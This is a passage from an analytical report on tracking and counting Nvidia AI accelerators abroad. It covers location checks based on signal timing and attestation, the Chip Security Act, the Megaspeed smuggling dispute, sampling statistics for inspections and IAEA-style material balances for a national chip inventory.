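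Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for refusing. The requirement also does not cover American clouds or companies that buy accelerators for their own use. The service apparently remains optional for customers outside the announced group.

Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If its accelerators sold for an average of $30,000, its data-centre revenue for the year to January 2026, excluding networking, would correspond to about 5.4 million of them. The service would then cover the equivalent of less than 2% of one year's sales.

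Some sellers will probably welcome the rule if it speeds up licences. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server seller with customers in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would promise to install the tool if that helped it get approval. He also worried that honest customers who had already passed their checks now faced another layer of compliance.

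### How a location check works

A location check has to establish which chip is answering and how far away it is. The distance part relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip can't be further away than

distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.

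If the owner of a Blackwell GPU claims that it is in Johor, a server in nearby Singapore can check by timing the chip's reply. A reply after 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or at least 26 through optical fibre, where light is about a third slower.

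A reply after 40 milliseconds is much less informative, because it could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Johor on a congested network. An owner can add delay but can't remove the time the signal needs to travel. A fast enough reply can therefore rule out China, but a slow one can't show that the chip is there.

A single server can place a chip only within a circle, and a 300-kilometre radius around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. Servers in other cities narrow the location to the area where their circles overlap. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish between two data centres in the same city.

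The other part of the check, called attestation, stops an owner from leaving a cheap computer in Johor to answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. Nvidia explains the method in its May 2026 introduction to Fleet Intelligence. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings and signs the results using certificates stored on the device. The agent sends the signed results to an Nvidia service, which checks the signature, compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The request normally includes a random number that the GPU must also sign, so the owner can't reuse an old answer.

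The same reply has to be both timed and signed by the GPU. If the server's ordinary processor answers the timed message and the GPU signs a separate one later, a relay computer in Johor could answer the first quickly and forward the second to a GPU in Shenzhen. It is safer to time the signed reply, but signing takes time, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance unless the checker knows how long that GPU model needs to sign.

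EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. Nvidia's published report format has fields for coordinates but none for a response time or a margin of error, so an auditor with only the report couldn't repeat the calculation. If the coordinates come partly from the internet address, a customer could change them by routing traffic through another country.

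Fleet Intelligence can monitor the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but it supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. For an H200, the service therefore collects a serial number but no signed proof that the GPU is genuine. Voltgrid News notes that even on newer chips, well-resourced opponents might be able to fake a permitted location.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

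Hidden trackers are a simpler method. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had put them in shipments of advanced chips that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice, and five others in the server business knew of trackers in shipments from makers such as Dell and Super Micro.

Investigators usually hid the trackers in the packaging. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and even inside the servers, according to two people. Dell said it was not aware of any government effort to put trackers in its shipments. Super Micro declined to discuss its security practices.

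These trackers report where a box or server goes without relying on the buyer's word, but they need batteries and a signal, and they fail once someone finds them. Resellers already look for them. Reuters cited a court filing in which one alleged smuggler told another to check a batch of servers carefully for trackers, and one person described images of resellers removing them.

Secret tracking devices are suited to criminal cases, where a single delivery to the wrong warehouse can justify a search. An inventory would need devices that worked for years on every accelerator, with the owner's consent. A government that secretly tracked hardware covered by an agreement would also give the other side a reason to refuse inspections.

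### The case for and against compulsory tracking

Nvidia's main public objection is about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches and backdoors into chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US proposal for encryption hardware with built-in government access. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia a few days earlier over alleged backdoors in the H20, so the company had reason to worry about foreign customers.

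This argument is good against letting a government switch off other people's computers, but weaker against a location check, which can work without any ability to disable the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports compulsory checks, says timing signals can protect privacy without government surveillance. Customers might still object, since regular check-ins tell somebody abroad which chips they have and roughly where. Inspectors could limit this by collecting only a country and a pass or fail result, but an inventory needs more information.

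The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who used to design chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

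Nvidia is about to make a version of the checks compulsory for some customers, so it is now hard to argue that they are infeasible for recent chips. It is fairer to call them untested, since a tool that works for cooperative customers may fail against an owner with engineers, money and physical possession of the chip. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

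The two sides also disagree about sales. Some industry groups fear that tracking would drive foreign buyers away. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects the opposite, because BIS could approve more exports if it could see where the chips went. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a June 2026 letter in which a group of companies backed compulsory checks and made a similar case. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, adds that BIS can't keep up with the current scale of smuggling. It's still unclear how buyers would react, but a cloud company in Malaysia that can't get a licence at all may well accept tracking in order to get chips.

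Nvidia has moved towards the supporters' position. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports Bloomberg's view that the November announcement was a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came a day before Huang faced Congress. Under it, Nvidia controls the tool and decides who must use it.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

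The Chip Security Act would give that decision to the US Commerce Department. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a House version followed the same month. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original bill as requiring "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export, and requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. According to Legis1, the House version would give the department 180 days after the bill became law to bring in the main requirements, starting with location verification.

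The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while Legis1 reports a vote of 42 to 0. By July, senators planned to include the bill in their version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

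Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate banking committee, backed the plan on 3 December, the day he questioned Huang. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the bill's supporters needed to attach it to the defence package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip bill's chances are good. It was not yet law on 5 December, and negotiators had not released the final text.

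The draft's usefulness for an inventory will depend largely on what the Commerce Department requires. Faisal describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring, and Newsroom America reports that the draft would accept site inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. If the department accepts statements alone, it will get records much like the end-user papers that sellers already collect. If it requires signed signals, it could build a regular record of newer chips abroad, though it would still need another way to cover the H200s.

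Like the licence rules, the act covers only exports, so a chip that stays in the United States would need no tag. Warren, who supports the act, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

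## Counting chips at the customer's site: the Megaspeed dispute

A supplier that doesn't trust a customer's paperwork and gets no signal from the chips can send people to look for them. Nvidia did this at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that keeps its servers in rented Malaysian data centres. The dispute over those visits is the fullest public test so far of whether a supplier can account for the chips it sold.

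Megaspeed began in 2023. Nvidia approved it within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026). US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and nobody had brought charges by 7 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

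### How much Megaspeed bought

An inspector needs to know how many chips to expect, but the published totals for Megaspeed's purchases differ widely. A letter of 11 November 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), puts them at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024, citing the New York Times. Three weeks later, Wyden and Warren's letter from the Senate Finance Committee put them at nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025, citing the Wall Street Journal.

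The figures probably differ because the two newspapers counted different companies' purchases. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026) describes the $4.8 billion as purchases by a Megaspeed affiliate, so the rest of the group could have bought the other $7 billion. The larger figure might also count some machines twice, if one Megaspeed company sold them to another. The dates don't explain the difference, because the larger figure starts three months earlier but stops in June 2025, while the smaller one has no end date.

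Later reports have blurred the distinction. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) attributes to Megaspeed itself $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of hardware bought from 2023 onward, including more than 136,000 GPUs. That is about $35,000 per GPU, a believable price if it includes a share of the server. At the same price, $12 billion would buy about 340,000 GPUs.

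The two totals differ by about 200,000 accelerators, roughly seven times the 29,000 H200s needed for a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations. If an inspector found exactly 136,000 accelerators at Megaspeed's sites, none would be missing according to the smaller total, but 60% would be missing according to the larger one.

Nvidia's records haven't settled the matter. According to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. Nvidia may have left out a server maker, or a company that was buying on Megaspeed's behalf. Nvidia can therefore compile a record of its partners' sales to a named customer when a government asks for one, but if Bloomberg is right, this record omitted more than enough chips for the training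 run.

### Why Nvidia stopped selling

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, said US authorities asked for Megaspeed records as early as late 2024, but he did not say which authority, EconoTimes reports. A joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, American agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

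Jensen Huang gave the Senate a more specific reason for the ban. Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres and found some equipment still in boxes, awaiting installation. Teter halted shipments when he learned that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia inspect some of those boxes, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026).

Teter reportedly gave another reason in a call with a White House official in about August 2026. He said Nvidia had stopped dealing with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around one of its executives, a person familiar with the call told Bloomberg. Both reasons could be true, but only the first helps an investigator assess the hardware, because a supplier should assume it doesn't know what is in a box the customer won't open.

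An honest customer might also have refused, because unpacking a server can damage it, and Megaspeed may not have wanted a supplier's staff handling equipment worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. But if those were its reasons, the two sides could have agreed to open a few boxes under supervision. Megaspeed says publicly that it cooperated with US inspections (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). That doesn't contradict Huang, because Nvidia's staff are not US officials.

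It is unclear who was told of the refusal, and when. Senator Mike Rounds asked Huang when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about the ban, and Huang said he didn't know. Huang told House members on 1 December that he had learned of the ban "quite a bit later". But Teter said under oath the next day that he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted the decision, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). The Select Committee on the CCP published the transcript of Teter's testimony on 7 December with *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026).

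A dated note of the refusal, listing the boxes and copied to the government, would have been better evidence than either man's memory. A supplier has good reason to require such notes if its salespeople would prefer to keep the customer.

### The chips that arrived after the ban

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has kept the ban in place. Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Stanciuc takes these figures from Mackenzie Hawkins's reporting for Bloomberg.

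The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation and usually comes in racks of 72 GPUs, so the imports were equivalent to about 244 racks. Each GPU can perform roughly 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. If a developer sustained 40% of that rate, the imported GPUs could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 66 days.

Nvidia's spokesman said the Commerce Department had since allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacement components to Megaspeed. These could hardly account for the imports. The first GB300 systems reached customers in July 2025, after the ban had begun, so Megaspeed had no GB300s from before the ban to repair.

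The timing also makes it unlikely that a server maker was only selling off chips it had bought before June. Nvidia almost certainly sold most of these GB300s to somebody after it stopped selling to Megaspeed. The buyer might have been a server maker with an earlier order to fill, a distributor, or a company whose name wasn't on Nvidia's list. EconoTimes reports scrutiny of whether the ban covered Megaspeed's affiliates.

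None of this shows that the imports were illegal, or that the chips left Malaysia. The United States didn't put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Nvidia told Bloomberg in 2025 that it had asked the government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off and was told it didn't.

The Megaspeed dispute shows that a supplier's ban achieves little if its partners don't apply it too. Nvidia can block an order from Megaspeed by checking the customer's name. To block an order from a server maker supplying Megaspeed, Nvidia needs the name of the server maker's customer before shipping the chips. Nvidia's own lists also seem to have been inconsistent, since Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, 17 months into the ban.

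### What the inspections established

Several parties have checked Megaspeed's hardware or promised to, with little published detail.

| Who checked | When | Where | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | By June 2025, on Huang's account | Megaspeed data centres in Malaysia | No evidence of diversion; some equipment in boxes |
| US agents with Singaporean officers | June 2025 | Megaspeed | No count in the public statement |
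| Nvidia | Reported in November 2025 | Sites that included, it told Washington, eight data-centre operators | Everything was where it should be |
| Nvidia | Reported in December 2025 | More warehouses | They held the missing hardware; no number given |
| Malaysia's trade ministry | Dates not given | Data centres where Speedmatrix is a tenant | The visits cleared nobody |
| A US law firm hired by Megaspeed | Announced in November 2026 | Not specified | No result reported by 7 December 2026 |

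Nvidia's two statements in late 2025 are hard to reconcile. In mid-November it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in its proper place. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. If some hardware was missing until December, the earlier checks can't have found all of it.

Bloomberg also contacted the data-centre operators, and two of the eight that Nvidia said it had visited replied that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment. Its account could still be true, because an operator that rents space to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, may not know the name Megaspeed, or the hardware may have moved since the visit. Nvidia could resolve the question by publishing the tenant's name and the date for each visit.

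News reports of Nvidia's visits don't show whether its staff read serial numbers or how many units they matched to the company's sales records, so "no evidence of diversion" could mean that staff checked every chip or that they only looked briefly at some racks. Teter described a post-shipment review of whether the exported hardware had reached the destination and customer named in the sales papers. That is the right question, but EconoTimes' account of his answers doesn't give the number of units either.

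Huang has made a much stronger claim. He told Bloomberg, "I counted every one of those chips," and Warren put that remark to him at the Senate hearing, according to International Business Times UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'* (2026).

He presumably meant that his staff had counted them. Ten people could count all 136,000 GPUs in about 28 working days at one minute each, and a script running on the servers could read the serial numbers much faster. But a full count would leave Nvidia with a list of at least 136,000 serial numbers and their locations, and a total it could give Congress. Instead, according to the House committee's Republican majority, Huang couldn't recall or didn't know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed.

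Huang's written statements have also become weaker. On 1 December he told the House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". The statement he submitted to the Senate for 3 December says only that he "did not believe" it was diverting them. Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that this would remain true even if investigators found diversion. Lawyers may have advised the change because of the criminal investigation, but a complete count of the chips would have allowed him to be firmer. In the same Senate statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that Nvidia had "teams of people looking at this issue" and would cooperate with government inquiries.

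The government's own inspection might be better evidence, because the agents didn't depend on Megaspeed for sales. The joint statement doesn't include a count from that inspection. In their letter of 11 November, the senators asked the Commerce and State Departments and the White House to preserve records of inventory verifications in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or other countries, so a count may exist.

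The New York Times reported that Commerce had halted that inquiry and passed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and said that a senior Commerce official had agreed to this. According to 黃 (2026), *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, Commerce officials replied that the senior official had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor intervened in the case. Outsiders will have trouble trusting the result of a check if the seller can talk to the people checking its customer during the check, even if everyone behaves properly.

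### The rack in Shanghai

Warren told the Senate hearing that, according to news reports, some of the chips Megaspeed bought had ended up in Shanghai, including at a data-centre project there. The best public evidence comes from loan documents, which support a similar but weaker claim.

Chinese companies that borrow against equipment file a description of it with regulators. In November 2026, Shanghai Shuoyao listed a GB300 rack, with its serial number, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a GB200 server in the papers for another loan. Both machines contain restricted Blackwell chips. TechSpot, which credits Bloomberg, reports that the documents give their location as the Yangtze River Delta Project, a site linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. A third company, which shares a parent with Shuoyao, had borrowed against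 Super Micro and Dell servers with chips from the older Hopper generation.

A public warranty database showed that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the GB300 rack. Gigabyte was given the serial number and asked who first bought the rack from it and when. It declined to answer, citing company policy, and said it complied with the law.

One serial number therefore linked a Shanghai loan file to a Taiwanese factory in a few steps. A clerk could find the first buyer in Gigabyte's sales ledger in minutes, but that buyer might be a distributor with no connection to Megaspeed. Until Gigabyte or a prosecutor names the buyer, the rack is evidence that Blackwell hardware reached the site, but not that Megaspeed sent it. TechSpot says there is no evidence that Megaspeed did.

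The loan file has weaknesses too. The borrower supplied the serial number, and a borrower who wanted a larger loan could copy one from a photograph. The database confirms that Gigabyte built a rack with that number, but only an in-person inspection can confirm that the rack is in Shanghai. The loan is also oddly large. At the price of Megaspeed's Malaysian imports, 72 GB300s would be worth about $3.2 million, less than a quarter of the amount borrowed. The lender may have accepted other collateral as well, or a Blackwell rack may cost far more in a country that can't legally import one.

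Shanghai Shuoyao has confirmed that it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and calls the relationship "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Megaspeed hasn't answered questions about the project, although in 2024 it used a rendering of the site when describing its largest data centre to investors. Nvidia did not respond to questions about the filings.

The Shanghai rack could be genuine even if Nvidia's claim to have counted every chip is true. Nvidia may have counted everything on its list of Megaspeed's hardware while this rack reached China through a buyer who was never on the list. The rack could also have left after the count.

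### Malaysia's visits and Megaspeed's census

On 13 November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry said that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. As part of regular monitoring, its officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix is a tenant, but Tan quotes the ministry as saying that the visits "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared".

The ministry also said that Speedmatrix imports its own servers and chips. Its landlords therefore have no purchase records for them, and Malaysia requires no permit for these imports. An official on a monitoring visit could count the machines in the hall but would have to ask Speedmatrix how many there should be. The ministry is now working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix re-exported any of its chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*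 (2026). Customs has the import declarations, so the two agencies together have a better chance of establishing the expected number.

On 12 November Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and to verify its export compliance independently. Three days later it told the Associated Press that outside lawyers were conducting an internal investigation and that Alice Huang had left the company in August 2025.

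A census has an advantage over Nvidia's visits, because Megaspeed can open its own boxes and has the invoices for everything it bought, whichever server maker or distributor sold it. But Megaspeed is the law firm's client and can decide how much of the result to publish. A total alone would be almost useless, because if the firm reported 136,000 GPUs, a reader would still need to know whether Megaspeed had bought 136,000 or 340,000.

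For its count to be convincing, the firm would have to start with purchases rather than the machines it finds. It could ask every supplier for the serial numbers of the machines sold to any company in the Megaspeed group, combine these into one list, and record whether each machine is present, returned, resold or missing. It could then give the list to the US and Malaysian governments without making it public.

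The firm also needs to hurry, because Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant and much of the stock has probably moved or soon will. Seven Southeast Asian companies, including three with Megaspeed in their names, are now on the US trade blacklist over the affair, according to Hanson. A blacklisted company may find it harder to keep its sites running, and some of the machines could end up with creditors or new owners.

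### How many units to check

An inspector doesn't have to read every serial number to find out whether a large share of them is missing. Suppose a list contains all the accelerators a company should have, and a fraction f of them is gone. A unit chosen at random from the list is present with probability 1 − f. If the inspector chooses n units, the probability that all of them are present is (1 − f)^n, so

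probability of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 5% of the units are missing and the inspector looks for 59 of them, the probability that all 59 are present is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The inspector therefore has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

| Share missing | Number missing from a stock of 136,000 | Units to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
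| 10% | 13,600 | 29 |
| 5% | 6,800 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,360 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 136 | 2,995 |

A sample of 59 works about as well for 136,000 accelerators as for 2,000, so sampling takes little work even at a large site. If 29,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs were missing, enough for the 100-day training run if they were H200s, an inspector would need to check a sample of only 13.

Small losses are harder to find. If one rack of 72 chips were missing from a shipment of 17,544 (0.4%), a sample of 59 would include a missing chip only about a fifth of the time. For a 95% chance of including one, the inspector would need to look for 729 chips.

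If all 59 sampled units are present, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the list is missing, but 5% of 136,000 is still 6,800 accelerators. A sample of this size also gives only a rough estimate of a loss. If three of the 59 are missing, the best estimate is that 5% of the list is missing, with a plausible range of about 1% to 14%, or 1,400 to 19,000 accelerators. If even one unit is missing without explanation, it makes sense to count the whole site.

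### What the formula assumes and what it misses

The formula assumes that the inspector chooses units at random and can check every unit chosen. Megaspeed's boxes show why this matters. If the missing chips are supposedly in boxes that nobody may open, and the inspector chooses only from the racks, the chance of discovery is zero however large the sample is. The inspector has to choose from the complete list and count as missing any unit the customer won't show.

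The inspector also has to choose each of the 59 units separately. Reading all 72 GPUs in one rack is quicker, but if the customer sells whole racks, this amounts to checking a single rack. If 5% of the racks were gone, that check would have only a 5% chance of finding the loss.

The customer shouldn't see the sample in advance, either, because a company that had sold thousands of accelerators could borrow back the few on the inspector's list. The inspector should draw the sample on arrival and give the customer only as long as it takes to walk to the rack.

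Swapped labels can fool an inspector even if the sample is properly chosen. A customer could put the serial number of a missing H200 on a broken or cheaper board, and an inspector who read only the labels would mark the H200 as present. US prosecutors allege something similar in the Super Micro case. Switching the machine on and reading the GPU's own serial number makes this harder. A signed reply from the GPU would be better still, but most of Megaspeed's early purchases were probably Hopper chips, which Nvidia's service can't check that way.

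Servers could also be moved between visits. Suppose Megaspeed claimed 1,000 servers in Johor and another 1,000 near Kuala Lumpur, but had only 1,000 in total. If inspectors counted Johor on Monday and Kuala Lumpur on Thursday, lorries could carry the same machines from one site to the other in between. Inspectors who recorded serial numbers at both sites would notice the repeats unless someone changed the labels on the way. Simultaneous visits would avoid the problem, as would tamper-evident seals on the racks. None of these measures would reveal what happens after the last visit, such as a server in Johor in June 2025 being moved to Shanghai by August.

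Sampling can't find units that were never on the list. Suppose Megaspeed had bought 136,000 accelerators, but Nvidia's list contained only 86,000 of them and the other 50,000 had gone to China. An inspector could check all 86,000 listed units and correctly report that none of them was missing.

Auditors partly deal with this by also choosing machines on the data-centre floor and looking for them on the list. If a tenth of the machines in the building were unlisted, 29 random choices from the floor would probably include one. This check misses unlisted machines that are not in the building. To learn about those, an inspector needs a record from someone else who handled them, such as the Malaysian trade records in which Bloomberg found the 17,544 GB300s.

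## Building a national inventory from company records

No company has a list of every accelerator in a country, but several companies have lists that overlap. Building a national inventory would mean merging these lists so that each accelerator has one entry, then comparing the total with a physical count.

### Joining the records

For the Malaysian order of 1,000 servers with eight H200s each, Nvidia's packing lists contain the serial numbers of the 8,000 boards it sent to a factory in Taiwan. The server maker's build list places those boards in 1,000 numbered chassis. The distributor's invoices and the operator's asset register each list 1,000 chassis. Adding up the accelerators in these four records would give 32,000, because each one would be counted four times.

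A clerk can avoid counting boards twice by starting from Nvidia's list, where each board appears once. The build list then shows which chassis each board went into, the invoices show who bought each chassis, and the asset register shows its building and rack. Without the build list, the clerk would have to guess which boards went into which chassis.

Governments also need to agree on what they are counting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) uses "AI accelerator" for the circuit board and "AI chip" for the processor on it. If one government counted boards and another counted processors, they would report different totals for boards that carry several GPUs.

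Matching leaves two sets of unmatched serial numbers. The first set belongs to accelerators that Nvidia shipped but no operator has registered. They may be in a warehouse, on a ship, scrapped or smuggled. The second set contains serial numbers that an operator has registered but Nvidia has no record of shipping, which suggests a typing error or a false label. A typing error puts one entry in each set, while a smuggled accelerator normally leaves an entry only in the first. If clerks mistype 0.5% of 140,000 serial numbers, 700 accelerators will seem to be missing and another 700 will seem never to have been shipped. The clerks can resolve most of these errors by looking for near-matches in the same chassis.

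The clerk then assigns each accelerator to a country as of an agreed date, such as 31 December, using the best recent evidence. A serial number that an inspector read from a running GPU should outrank the operator's register, which should outrank an end-user statement or a delivery address. Billing addresses shouldn't count, since they would have put half a million extra chips in Singapore. If a server is at sea on the agreed date, the sending country could keep it on its list until the receiver confirms it has arrived.

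The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, compares senders' and receivers' figures in the same way and calls the gap a shipper/receiver difference. Customs records show a large gap of this kind between Malaysia and China. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. At $300,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight accelerators, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 51,000 to 85,000 accelerators.

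Epoch calls the pattern consistent with smuggling, but the figures don't prove it. Customs services often record where imports were made but only the next destination of exports. If a Malaysian factory sold a server through a trader in Hong Kong, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Hong Kong. Serial numbers on both declarations would show whether they covered the same machines.

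### The material balance

Once the government has a figure for the stock at the start of the year, it can work out how many accelerators should be there at the end:

expected stock = opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − retirements.

The unexplained difference is the expected stock minus the physical count. The IAEA uses the same equation for nuclear material.

The table below is a worked example for one year in an imaginary country. The figures in brackets are standard errors, the typical size of an unintentional error. The true value should be within two standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time.

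| Item | Thousands of chips (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 (2) |
| Domestic production | 0 |
| Imports | 60 (3) |
| Exports | 12 (1) |
| Retirements | 8 (1.5) |
| Expected stock | 140 (4.0) |
| Physical count | 131 (2) |
| Unexplained difference | 9 (4.5) |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

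√(2² + 3² + 1² + 1.5² + 2²) = √20.25 = 4.5.

The 9,000 missing chips therefore amount to two standard errors. If no chips were actually missing, honest mistakes would produce a shortfall at least that large about 2.3% of the time. If 50 countries reported every year and inspectors raised an alarm at two standard errors, they would accuse about one innocent country a year. If they raised it at three, they would accuse one about every 15 years.

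The drawback of the higher setting is that a loss of 13,500 chips would have only an even chance of raising the alarm, because mistakes are as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. For a 95% chance, about 21,000 chips would have to be missing. 13,500 H200s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about seven months.

Better records would lower that number. The IAEA distinguishes between separate items and material in bulk, such as powder. It expects some difference between the records and the physical stock of bulk material, because measurements are imperfect. The expected uncertainty is 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant and 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant. For separate items, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Accelerators are separate items, yet the uncertainty in the example is about 3% of the expected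 stock, because the imaginary country is estimating quantities that it could count.

If the government had serial numbers for every import, the standard error would fall from 4,500 to about 3,400 chips, and the alarm would go off at about 10,000 chips. With serial numbers for everything, the government could also identify the 9,000 missing chips and ask their last known owners about them.

The closing count becomes the next year's opening stock, so a loss that nobody investigates disappears from the accounts. Someone who took 9,000 chips every year might never trigger an alarm set at 13,500. To catch this, inspectors can add up the differences over several years. After two years the total would be 18,000 with a standard error of 5,700, which is just over three standard errors and enough to raise the alarm. The standard error is this small because any error in the count between the two years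 raises one year's difference by as much as it lowers the other's, so it cancels out in the total.

### Shared errors and deliberate falsehood

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but they may have a common cause. If officials estimated both the opening stock and the imports by dividing total spending by the same average price, a price that was too low would make both estimates too high. Their standard errors would then add up to 5,000, the standard error of the unexplained difference would rise from 4,500 to 5,700, and the alarm would go off only at about 17,000.

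Epoch AI warns that in its *AI Chip Owners* database, the estimated ranges for two companies' Nvidia hardware can overlap even when one almost certainly owns more than the other. This happens because both ranges depend on the same uncertain figure for Nvidia's total sales.

Other shared errors are harder to notice because they cancel out. If inspectors overlook the same hall of 5,000 accelerators at both the opening and closing counts, the unexplained difference doesn't change, even though the inventory is 5,000 too low every year.

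Standard errors also don't account for false reporting. A government that wanted to hide the loss of 9,000 chips could report 17,000 retirements instead of 8,000. The expected stock would then be 131,000, which matches the count. Smuggled arrivals are even easier to hide, because the material balance can only detect chips leaving the declared stock. A government can leave smuggled chips out of its import figures and keep inspectors away from the building that holds them.

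Matching several companies' records makes lying harder, unless the people who keep them are working together. In the Taiwanese case over exports of AI servers, prosecutors have charged staff from both Nvidia and Super Micro, the two sides of the first sale. They say 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. Nvidia said it would help the authorities resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its own cooperation led to the arrests of two former employees. If employees at both companies did agree to record the same false customer, comparing the two companies' files would not reveal it.

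An honest count can also go out of date quickly. In December 2025, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used chips first installed in data centres abroad. After server companies had inspected them, the installations were dismantled and the chips shipped to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). If the report is right, the inspectors' figures could have been correct on the day of the inspection and wrong soon afterwards.

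### Hardware sold before records began

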